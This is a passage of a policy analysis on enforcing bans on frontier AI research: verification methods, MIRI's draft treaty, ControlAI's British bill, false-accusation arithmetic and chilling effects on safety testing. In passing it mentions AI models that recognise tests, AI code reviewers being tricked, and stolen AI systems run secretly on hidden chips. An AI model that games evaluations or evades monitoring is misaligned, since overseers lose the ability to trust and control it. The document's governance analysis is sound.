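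Nine of the 36 improvements needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculations, and checking them didn't require training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. Among the improvements in the data that needed significant computing, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued until 2028, a typical experiment would need hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s and be much easier to detect. But Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

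A legislature can therefore define "development" to include work that its inspectors have little chance of seeing.

### Methods for verifying research limits

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher asks how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. His methods are hard to judge because he does not specify which research the ban would cover. For example, software that monitors chips might distinguish training from ordinary use, but it would have more trouble with the difference between a forbidden experiment and a lawful one.

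Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with good security and secret data centres, a known AI company that is very capable but generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group. The academic or small group would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

He lists 28 methods, though he warns that some are not ready and others may turn out to be undesirable.

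#### Finding secret projects

Eight of the methods are for projects that nobody has declared:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, from people who know about them | Someone has to be willing to talk |
| Intelligence on known targets | Suspicious messages, hiring or chip rentals | Intrudes on people who may be innocent |
| Intelligence on unknown targets | Projects that nobody suspected | Research needs few chips, so there is little to find |
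| Interviews with researchers and officials | Whether someone has done restricted work | People can lie |
| International search warrants | Notes, code and experiment records | Tip-offs, or overreach by foreign authorities |
| Public orders from leaders to obey the ban | Nothing directly, but they may encourage reports | Not really a form of verification |
| Polygraphs | Signs that someone is lying | Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening |
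| Sting operations | People willing to join a secret project or rent chips to it | Catch only people who take the bait |

Scher puts whistleblowers first and would pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers 10–30% of the money it collects through a tip and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since a researcher who exposes a government's secret project could hardly stay in the country.

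Search warrants are a promising way to enforce a ban because research is difficult and people keep written records as they work. An analyst's conclusions may fit on one page, but she probably also has drafts, messages and earlier versions of her code. An inspector still needs a reason to search her computer rather than someone else's.

#### Monitoring known organisations

A government would know about most of the companies with the skill to do frontier research. Scher would require them to declare themselves and accept monitoring, for which he lists twelve methods:

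| Method | What it could reveal | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code and documents | New training methods | Inspectors must know that it covers everything and that nobody has tricked the AI |
| Resident auditors | Violations in daily work | Outsiders may see trade secrets |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Restricted work on those devices | Staff lose privacy |
| Checks on the use of chip design tools | Forbidden chip designs | Useful only if the ban covers chip research |
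| Checks on chip factories | Chips that perform better than they should | Useful only if the ban covers chip research |
| Signed statements from several employees | Violations that one of them refuses to deny | Ineffective against a very competent violator |
| Advance registration of research plans | Accidental violations before they happen | The effects of research are hard to predict |
| Review before publication | Restricted results in a draft paper | Ends some open sharing of code |
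| Training for researchers | Nothing directly, but it supports whistleblowing | Not a form of verification |
| Records that inspectors can request | Restricted work in notes, code or computing logs | Weaker evidence than auditors can gather |
| Tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in ability | Inspectors need the model, and some models can recognise tests |
| Secure workplaces | Little directly, but they make monitoring harder to evade | Staff cannot use personal devices |

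Some of these methods are already common in dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But these inspectors observe pumps and control rooms, whereas an auditor at an AI company would have to understand the research well enough to recognise a forbidden idea.

Advance registration would also make it harder for a company to claim that it had misunderstood the rules if it registered one experiment and ran another.

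#### Checking chips and limiting the spread of knowledge

Inspectors could use five methods to monitor the AI chips that governments already know about. Scher especially favours reviewing training code. A team might discover a new technique on a few hidden chips, but it would then want a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors there could see that the technique was new. A team that also had a large secret data centre could avoid the inspectors.

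Inspectors could also screen requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Users might disguise their requests, and the screening would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster because running a model takes few chips. The other three methods are checking the training data, looking for suspicious patterns in a chip's power and memory use, and letting chips run only approved models. Scher compares the last to the software locks on digital films and music, which have a poor record.

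His final three methods aim to stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. Governments could prevent companies from creating models that can do AI research, secure any that already exist, and protect companies' training methods from theft. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would probably rule out most new programming assistants. Evaluators also cannot yet prove from a failed test that a model lacks an ability.

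#### The hardest cases

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. At present, a secret project needs both chips and scarce experts, whose colleagues may notice that they have disappeared. If AI systems could do most of the research, the project would need only the chips.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated review to be best for checking declared companies. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements would be fairly easy to set up, but much of the chip monitoring still needs research. He is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban overall, and warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

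That warning is important because the methods best suited to finding someone doing banned research on a laptop involve watching people. Inspecting a data centre need not reveal much about anyone's private life, but a government would have to spy on a researcher to learn what she does at home.

### Article IX of MIRI's agreement

MIRI's agreement would give much of this work to national governments. Under Article IX of the version by Scher and colleagues, each country must create or empower an agency with three duties:

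- It keeps in touch with researchers who work on topics close to the restricted ones and explains the limits to them.
- It punishes people who do restricted research, with penalties that are proportionate but severe enough to deter others.
- It runs a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and passes the reports to the international Research Controls division.

The agency's contact with researchers may be as useful as its power to punish. A researcher who already knows an official is more likely to ask whether a doubtful project is allowed before starting it. But Article IX does not guarantee that people who report their own accidental discoveries will escape punishment, so a researcher who finds a forbidden method by chance might prefer to delete it and keep quiet.

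Other countries would want to check the agency's work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also monitor where people with relevant experience are employed. An earlier version, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, would let an international agency conduct the interviews and would include monitoring researchers' "whereabouts".

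The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would be expensive because AI companies pay high salaries, but it would give many researchers a reason to cooperate.

The more broadly governments define restricted research, the more people they have to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. Top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, the main chip companies employ around a million, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with the technical staff at the leading AI companies, but not with everyone who might analyse a model's results.

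The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but admits that a smaller one "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware."

Article X would protect whistleblowers and let countries request inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has yet requested one.

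### Inspections and reporting under the British bill

ControlAI's May draft would give British officials a detailed set of powers. Clause 12 would help them find large users of AI chips by requiring designated suppliers to record who their customers are, how much computing power they get and, if known, what they use it for. Any supplier that suspects a crime would have to report it.

Under clause 25, the home secretary could order a "challenge inspection" of anyone with certain duties under the bill, or anyone reasonably suspected of the main development offences. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and test AI systems. They could also stop a company from watching the tests or keeping detailed results, so that it could not train its next model to pass them.

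Inspectors could use the clause without a judge's warrant, but not to enter a private home. This sensibly protects privacy, but it also excludes a place where someone might easily do forbidden design work on a laptop. The police could still apply for an ordinary search warrant if they had enough evidence.

A government can have powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems without banning research. In October 2026, British ministers proposed broad powers of this kind over companies anywhere in the world in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

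#### Stopping work and preserving evidence

Clause 26 would let the home secretary issue a suspension notice, which orders someone to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. The home secretary would have to reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A preservation notice under clause 27 would forbid people from deleting or changing information that may be relevant. Clause 28 would require anyone subject to these powers to help officials.

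Emergency directions under clause 29 go further, because the home secretary could give one to a company that had done nothing unlawful. A listed skill in one of the company's systems would only need to have reached, or be approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The home secretary would have to consider less restrictive measures first. A direction could last six months, and the home secretary would have to give Parliament the reasons for renewing it.

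The suspension notice has fewer safeguards than the emergency direction. It must specify a period, but the bill sets no maximum and does not require a report to Parliament. A mistaken notice could therefore stop a small laboratory's work long enough to bankrupt it. The laboratory could ask a court to review the decision, but a special appeal with a short deadline would protect it better. Anyone who disobeyed any of these notices or directions without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

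#### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 would protect people who report accidental results if they had taken prescribed precautions. It would also reduce the liability of someone who gives useful information about another person's crime before becoming a suspect. This incentive to report others could be very effective in a large company, where each participant would know that a colleague might report first.

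Clause 24 would create anonymous channels for whistleblowers and make it a crime to retaliate against them. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach would also get immunity from prosecution "under this Part".

Clause 24 of the bill limits its immunity to offences under "this Part", which may be a mistake. The clause is in Part 4, but the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the immunity would cover obstructing an inspector, and perhaps contributing to someone else's offence, but not developing superintelligence or automating AI research. An engineer deciding whether to expose her employer would want to know this. ControlAI could fix the problem by changing "this Part" to "this Act".

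### A hypothetical example of false accusations

Even a fairly accurate detection method can flag many more innocent people than guilty ones if violations are rare. The following numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many people would break a ban or how accurate the methods would be.

Suppose a country monitors 100,000 researchers, of whom 100 are breaking the law. An automated review of their code and messages flags 90% of the violators and 2% of everyone else. That amounts to 90 violators and 1,998 law-abiding researchers, so only about one in 23 of the people flagged is breaking the law.

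Officials would probably check the 2,088 people again, perhaps through interviews, before charging them. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, it catches 81 of the 90 violators and flags about 40 of the 1,998 innocent people.

The second check helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. The software might flag a researcher because her lawful work resembles forbidden work, and the same resemblance could mislead an interviewer. In the last row of the table, the second check also flags half of the innocent people the first one flagged.

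| Check | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Second check with unrelated mistakes | 81 | About 40 | 67% |
| Second check that repeats half the mistakes | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

Each further check also loses some of the violators. After two checks, 19 of the original 100 have escaped.

Checking more often wrongly flags more people. If the government ran the first check every month, and its mistakes each month were unrelated, it would wrongly flag about 21,500 people at least once in a year.

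A narrower ban would help because officials could monitor fewer people. If they watched only 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, and 50 of the violators worked there, the first check would catch 45 violators and wrongly flag 99 other people. Nearly a third of the suspects would be guilty. Officials would miss the 50 violators who worked elsewhere, but they could investigate each suspect properly.

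The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do next. A company asked to explain a piece of code loses an hour, but if officials seize a researcher's computers and suspend her project, she may lose her job before anyone discovers the mistake. A sensible law would let officials ask questions on the basis of a weak signal, but require separate evidence before they conduct a search or issue a suspension notice.

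### Selective prosecution and distrust between states

Critics can argue that if a law forbids many common activities and officials can detect only a few of them, officials will mostly punish people who are easy to find. For example, a professor who posts her results online would be more likely to be punished than a company that hides its results.

A very broad ban also gives prosecutors too much choice. If the American bill covers today's leading models, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues, prosecutors could charge almost any company with an advanced model and would have to choose which. A government could use that choice to punish its critics and spare its allies.

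Another weakness of ControlAI's British draft is that it does not require official consent for a prosecution. In England, private citizens and organisations can usually start a criminal prosecution unless the statute requires such consent, so a campaign group or a commercial rival could try to prosecute a laboratory for a crime that carries a life sentence. The Director of Public Prosecutions can take over such a case and stop it, but it would be simpler to require the director's consent at the start.

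Under an international ban, a government may be unable to prove that it is complying. Suppose that American intelligence finds three researchers in Shenzhen working on a banned algorithm. They might be acting alone or as part of a secret state project. The Chinese government could truthfully deny any involvement and still have no way to convince the Americans. The ban on computer modelling in the Iran nuclear deal led to similar doubts.

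These suspicions could lead governments to cheat because they expect their rivals to cheat. In his 2025 talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might each divert some chips before inspectors arrived and recruit top scientists for a secret project.

Monitoring chips reduces this danger but does not remove it. If each government is fairly sure that the other has no large secret data centre, it can tolerate some doubt about what a few researchers are writing on their laptops. Without that confidence, a ban on research will do little to reassure either government.

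### What a ban could stop without catching everyone

Supporters of a broad ban can reply that a law can be effective without catching every violator. Modern AI research depends on salaries, investors, conferences and teams whose members can talk freely. A company cannot openly hire 500 people to do something illegal, and a professor cannot easily get a grant for it. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and be employed, so governments could begin by restricting the funding and publication of dangerous research.

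Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The remaining researchers would also lack the large computers they need to learn which ideas work at scale.

Even cutting research effort only to the top of that range, a tenth, could keep a compute cap effective for much longer. If the cap would otherwise stay effective for a little over six years, and progress slowed in proportion to effort, the cut would extend that to about 63 years, long enough for MIRI's purposes.

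Progress would probably slow by less than that. Several teams often look for the same improvement at once, so most discoveries would still be made if most of the teams were gone. The people willing to break the law might also include some very good researchers, or work for a government that gives them everything they need. If losing nine-tenths of the effort only halved the pace, the cap would last less than 13 years.

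Harsh sentences would not make up for weak detection. In a review of deterrence research that Scher cites, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that a high chance of being caught deters people more than a long sentence does. The threat of life imprisonment may frighten the staff of a well-known company, where auditors and colleagues could discover a violation, but it would have less effect on someone who worked alone and expected never to be caught.

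A ban on publication also makes inspectors' work harder. Scher suggests that they could watch for people who openly ignore the ban, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency studies scientific papers for signs of nuclear work. If researchers stop publishing, their ideas spread more slowly, but officials lose one of the easiest ways to learn what they are doing.

The supporters are probably right that a ban could end most organised research, and the critics are right that it could not reliably stop individuals from doing design and analysis. A legislature could therefore apply its broadest restrictions to funding, large teams and the use of big clusters, which leave records. It could limit the criminal offence for individuals to a few specific kinds of research and require evidence of what the person did.

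Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their proposed agreement, but they consider the race to superintelligence a greater threat to freedom because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an extremely powerful technology. If they are right, that is a good reason to prevent superintelligence, but it does not show that governments must monitor researchers. For the first few years, strict limits on computing power might prevent superintelligence with much less surveillance.

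The supporters' case also depends on people doing the research. An AI system does not need a salary or conferences, and someone who stole one and had enough hidden chips could run many copies as researchers at once. Removing jobs and funding would then achieve much less. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but they would first have to find the chips running those systems.

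## How much lawful research a broad ban would deter

A government that cuts off funding, jobs and publication for research on superintelligence will also deter some lawful research, because people will fear that a court might find their work unlawful. This is called a chilling effect. For example, a company may cancel a safety test because its lawyers can't rule out a prosecution, even if they think the test is legal.

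Nobody has measured how much lawful research a broad AI ban would deter, since the main proposals are not yet law. Economic theory explains what would make the effect larger or smaller, and past restrictions on research into stem cells and dangerous germs give some idea of its size.

### Why people may take too much care or too little

An uncertain law does not always make people more cautious. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) analyses when it does. An earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics.

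In their model, a person chooses how much risk to take, x. More risk brings her a larger benefit, B(x), but also causes more expected harm to other people, L(x). If a court decides that she took too much risk, she pays for all the harm. She doesn't know where the court will draw the line, only the probability F(x) that it will fall below the risk she chose. Her expected gain is therefore:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

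The best level of risk for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would benefit her exactly as much as it would harm others. Whether she chooses that level depends on whether this expression is positive or negative (the prime marks a rate of change):

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The term before the minus sign is the extra harm from a little more risk, multiplied by her chance of escaping liability. This gives her a reason to take too much risk, because she may never have to pay. The term after the minus sign is the increase in her chance of being liable, multiplied by the full amount she would then owe, and it makes her too cautious. If the second term is larger, the expression is negative and she takes less risk than would be best for society.

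A vague law deters too much when a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of a large punishment, and too little when care barely changes that chance.

People can be too cautious even when judges are unbiased. In one of Calfee and Craswell's examples, the court is as likely to set the legal limit too strictly as too leniently, and people are still too careful unless the best level of risk is close to zero. Supporters of a ban could say that it is close to zero for superintelligence, in which case the example predicts too little care. But the example also assumes that someone who barely exceeds the limit pays only for the harm she caused. If she could go to prison for decades, she would have a strong reason to stay well within the limit, especially if she dislikes risking large losses.

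In earlier models of deterrence, people usually had only two options, such as committing murder or not, so nobody could be too law-abiding. That is a reasonable model of someone who sets out to build a superintelligence, but not of an evaluator, who chooses among many versions of a test and may learn less from the legally safer ones.

### A worked example of a safety test

Take an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can hack. Her full test includes training a copy of the model briefly on hacking exercises, which the British bill might treat as improving a forbidden skill. A reduced test leaves out the training and might miss a dangerous ability. The full test is worth £100,000 to her laboratory and the reduced one £60,000. (All the figures are invented.)

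Her lawyer thinks the full test is lawful but sees a 2% chance that a court would convict her. Leaving out the training lowers the chance to 0.5% or 1.5%, depending on how judges interpret the law. The table shows what each test is worth after subtracting the expected loss from a conviction.

| Cost of a conviction | Chance of conviction for the reduced test | Value of full test | Value of reduced test | Best choice |
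|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million | 0.5% | £20,000 | £40,000 | Reduced test |
| £4 million | 1.5% | £20,000 | £0 | Full test |
| £10 million | 0.5% | −£100,000 | £10,000 | Reduced test |
| £10 million | 1.5% | −£100,000 | −£90,000 | No test |

At the lower penalty, the researcher scales back her test only if doing so makes her much safer. At the higher penalty, she never runs the full test, and she gives it up altogether if scaling it back would offer little protection.

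The full test might also give the public information worth £1 million, because it would keep a dangerous model off the market. She doesn't receive that benefit, so it doesn't affect her choice. Calfee and Craswell's model assumes that the person keeps all the gains from her activity. It leaves out benefits to the public, so it probably understates how much safety research a harsh law would deter.

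The same £10 million penalty might not deter a secretive developer. If he thinks his chance of conviction is only one in a thousand, his expected penalty is £10,000, so he would still go ahead with a forbidden project worth £100,000. A broad ban with weak enforcement could therefore deter the evaluator but not the developer.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime to possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A 2002 law required laboratories that held certain listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register and their staff to pass security checks. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that prominent bioscientists feared the new penalties after the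 first prosecutions.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for harm to research by counting papers, authors and collaborations in work on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not regulate, as a comparison.

The field grew. More papers appeared each year, new researchers joined, and more organisations worked together. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost far more. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for the number of papers per million dollars of research funding:

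| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so something besides the laws was raising costs. After adjusting for that, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7 times and the cost of an Ebola paper about 1.5 times.

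Even those increases may not all be due to the laws. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the type of research, such as a move towards expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Governments had also greatly increased funding, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently for a while. Morse's objections are sound, though he is not neutral. He worked at one of the agencies that run the programme and co-chaired the committee that designed its original rules.

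Researchers' accounts suggest that biosecurity laws slowed their work. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. An Army scientist said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, an article in The Scientist, that she had waited nine months for one sample. Clearance to enter her laboratory's most secure area took about a month when she joined in 1998, but new staff later waited six to nine months just to start training.

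Besides delaying research, the select agent rules led more than one well-known scientist to publicly give up work on these agents rather than comply. In a later survey, many researchers worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers, although 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

Dias and colleagues also found that international collaboration fell in the part of anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Because the laws were mainly about possession, this might be a chilling effect on less restricted work, though a bibliometric study can't establish why the collaborations ended.

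The laws seem to have made this research slower and more expensive without reducing the amount of it. But government funding for it also grew substantially over the same period. Under an AI ban, governments would be trying to take money out of the restricted field, so related lawful projects might not get the funding they needed to cover the extra costs.

### Stem cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. They could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federally funded work.

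Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research the funding policy prevented. They counted the later papers, inside and outside the United States, that cited 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. If the American share of later work fell in stem cells and not in RNA interference, the policy was probably responsible.

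In 2001, American research building on the stem cell papers fell to about half of the expected level. It was 59% below that level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

Output at the top 25 universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other institutions fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. Richer universities could replace federal money more easily. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised around $50 million from donors by 2006. In AI, large companies could likewise pay for the lawyers and security needed to comply with a strict law, while a student or a small nonprofit might have to stop their research.

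The fall began in 2001, and much of it came before the new policy could have affected published work. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists may have held back because they did not know what the new president would decide. An AI ban that leaves its main definitions to later regulations could likewise lead researchers to hold back until those definitions are settled.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect between 2001 and 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference. Both studies found an early dip followed by a recovery, so they disagree less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted papers on the subject over a longer period, so the dip affected their result less.

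Furman and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to state governments, which spent $250 million on the field in 2007. California alone had set aside $3 billion over ten years, and *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates that the state produced 20% more stem cell papers than it otherwise would have. But Furman and colleagues note that little state money had arrived when the recovery began, and they give more weight to private donors and foreign partners.

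#### Work that moved abroad

American stem cell scientists increasingly worked with colleagues in countries that allowed the research. From 2002 to 2010, they collaborated with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. In other stem cell research, the ratio was only 1.5. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told a researcher that American reluctance gave their countries an opportunity.

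For an AI ban, the countries that restricted human embryonic stem cell research may be a better guide than the United States, because many of them made some of this research illegal instead of only refusing to fund it. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and six others together contributed to 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% in other stem cell research and 25% in RNA interference. Public opinion may explain part of the gap, and the countries' laws varied, but the gap was large and lasted for years.

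ControlAI's bill would leave a similar way out. Under clause 38, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A cautious evaluator could therefore run her test in Paris. A company that wanted to build a superintelligence could also move there, provided it did not keep a substantial part of the work in Britain. Britain would lose the evaluator's useful research and still face the danger from the company's work. A worldwide treaty would prevent both the company and the evaluator from avoiding the ban by moving abroad.

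### Outside testers of AI models

The most direct evidence from AI concerns contracts rather than criminal law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service were discouraging honest research into the safety of released models. The leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Someone who deliberately made a chatbot produce dangerous material could be sued or lose an account she might need for all her other work. Companies had already suspended some researchers without warning or a chance to appeal.

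Longpre and colleagues report that many testers waited for someone else to try a kind of test first and then copied it closely, while some showed their findings only to close contacts. They also describe an incentive to choose milder problems, for example by testing text when images might have revealed something worse. Counting published papers would not reveal this shift, because a researcher who switches to a safer topic still publishes.

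These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not from a survey, so they don't show how many projects people abandoned. The authors also do this kind of testing and were arguing for protection. Still, the behaviour they describe fits Calfee and Craswell's model well, because testers gave up some useful information to reduce their chance of punishment.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which protects people who follow agreed rules. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They would also protect these researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for the researchers.

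Computer security researchers have a longer history of such disputes. After legal threats and lawsuits against academics, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge "good-faith security research" under the main federal anti-hacking law. To qualify, researchers must look for a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. A prosecution policy is quick to adopt, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing.

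A company can exempt a researcher from its own terms of service but not from a criminal statute, so under the British or American bill, only the legislature could provide a dependable safe harbour.

### Lawful work and the work a ban is meant to stop

None of these cases was a criminal ban on an entire line of AI work. The pathogen laws carried prison sentences but let approved laboratories continue. The American stem cell policy withheld funding but made nothing illegal, and the AI companies' terms were contracts.

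A ban is meant to deter some research, so a fall in the total number of projects would not show that the law had gone too far. If 200 of 1,000 AI projects were forbidden and 800 were lawful, one law might stop 180 forbidden projects and 120 lawful ones, while another might stop 100 forbidden projects and 200 lawful ones. Both would reduce total research by 30%, but the first would stop 90% of the forbidden projects and 15% of the lawful ones, while the second would stop 50% of the forbidden projects and 25% of the lawful ones. Scher's guess that effort on frontier research would fall by at least nine-tenths is about the research a ban targets, so it doesn't indicate how much other research would be lost.

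A broad ban may well deter more lawful research than the restrictions in the earlier cases did. The proposed sentences are much longer than those in the pathogen laws, and safety work is harder to tell apart from capability work than one microbe is from another. American stem cell scientists could also find another funder, but private funding would not make research legal under a criminal ban.

Researchers who leave a banned field have to work on something else. Furman and colleagues decided not to use other stem cell research as their main comparison because scientists could easily move into it from embryonic stem cell research. AI researchers who could no longer build more capable models might similarly move into safety research, if the law made clear that they would not risk prison by doing so. A narrow ban might therefore even increase safety research. A broad ban would make the move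 less attractive, because safety research could carry some of the same legal risk.

### What each remedy would cost the ban

A legislature can protect lawful research in several ways, but each weakens the ban a little or makes it more expensive to run.

| Remedy | Whom it protects | What it costs the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for safety research | Anyone whose work fits the description | Developers can present capability work as safety work |
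| Licence | Approved people and projects | Delay, and more places from which a dangerous model could leak |
| Government-run testing | Officials and the people they hire | Public money, and a risk of leaks from the government itself |
| Advance ruling | People who follow the plan they submitted | Staff time, and applicants learn exactly where the line is |
| Protection for accidental findings | People who report unexpected results | A developer could plan an "accident" |
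| Lower penalties for minor breaches | People who work close to the line | Less deterrence for small violations |

#### Exemptions for safety research

A broad exemption would protect the most research with the least delay, but it would be the easiest to abuse. Even honest safety research can make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They were working on a safety problem, how to help people communicate goals that are hard to write down. The same approach later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A regulator who asked the researchers about their purpose could have received a truthful answer and still not foreseen the result.

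The "bona fide research" exception in American biological weapons law also relies on the researcher's stated purpose, but the select agent rules reduce this weakness by requiring registration and security checks. An AI law with only the exception would rely entirely on stated purpose.

A better exemption would describe permitted acts and attach conditions to them. For example, an exemption for elicitation in hacking tests could require evaluators to delete any improved copy of the model and tell the training team only whether the model passed. These conditions would make it hard to use the test to build a model that is better at hacking. They would also stop the developer from learning how to fix the model, so the law might allow evaluators to share detailed results about some faults, such as dishonesty, but not about dangerous skills.

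#### Licences and government-run testing

Licences let officials decide who does the work. Before the anthrax attacks, American officials did not know how many laboratories held the bacterium, according to *Improving the Select Agent Program* (Gronvall, 2008). By the end of 2012 they had registered over 400 facilities and approved more than 13,000 people. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. This is a good record, though nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

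The programme caused long delays partly because it at first applied the same controls to every agent on its list, however dangerous. In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments in charge to identify the most dangerous agents, and a panel chose 13 for stricter security. An AI regulator could match its controls to the risk from the start, with quick registration for tests on small models and a full review for tests on the most capable. The British bill already requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to risk, but it has no licence that would protect a researcher from the main offences.

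A licence does not guarantee that its holder is trustworthy. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, so giving all dangerous testing to the government would also be risky. State evaluators would have less commercial reason than a company to make a model stronger, but their laboratory could still leak, and a government might want a powerful hacking tool for itself.

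A government monopoly would probably also miss some faults. Longpre and colleagues list problems that outside researchers found in released models, including safeguards that failed in less widely spoken languages and ways to remove safeguards through the companies' own customisation services. A small team of officials might have found some of these, but would be unlikely to think of everything that thousands of independent testers would try.

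#### Advance rulings

An advance ruling reduces the uncertainty that causes over-caution. In the worked example, if a binding ruling cut the chance of conviction for the full test to 0.1%, the test would be worth £90,000 to the laboratory, even with a £10 million penalty.

Companies seem to value this kind of certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. A regulator that gives precise answers could therefore draw the line somewhat more strictly, and lawful research might still gain overall.

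A developer could ask the regulator about one variation after another until it finds the most aggressive project that the regulator will allow. The regulator could limit this danger by refusing to rule on repeated versions of the same plan. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how people respond to uncertain law, also concludes that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant behaviour, although this result is theoretical.

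#### Accidental findings and smaller penalties

Morse reports that researchers' fear of accidental violations could undermine the aims of the pathogen rules. ControlAI's self-reporting scheme is meant to avoid the same problem in AI, and it weakens the ban only slightly as long as the developer has to give up the result. Without that condition, a company could run risky experiments, report each breakthrough as a surprise and keep using it. Registering experiments beforehand would help officials tell whether a breakthrough was really accidental.

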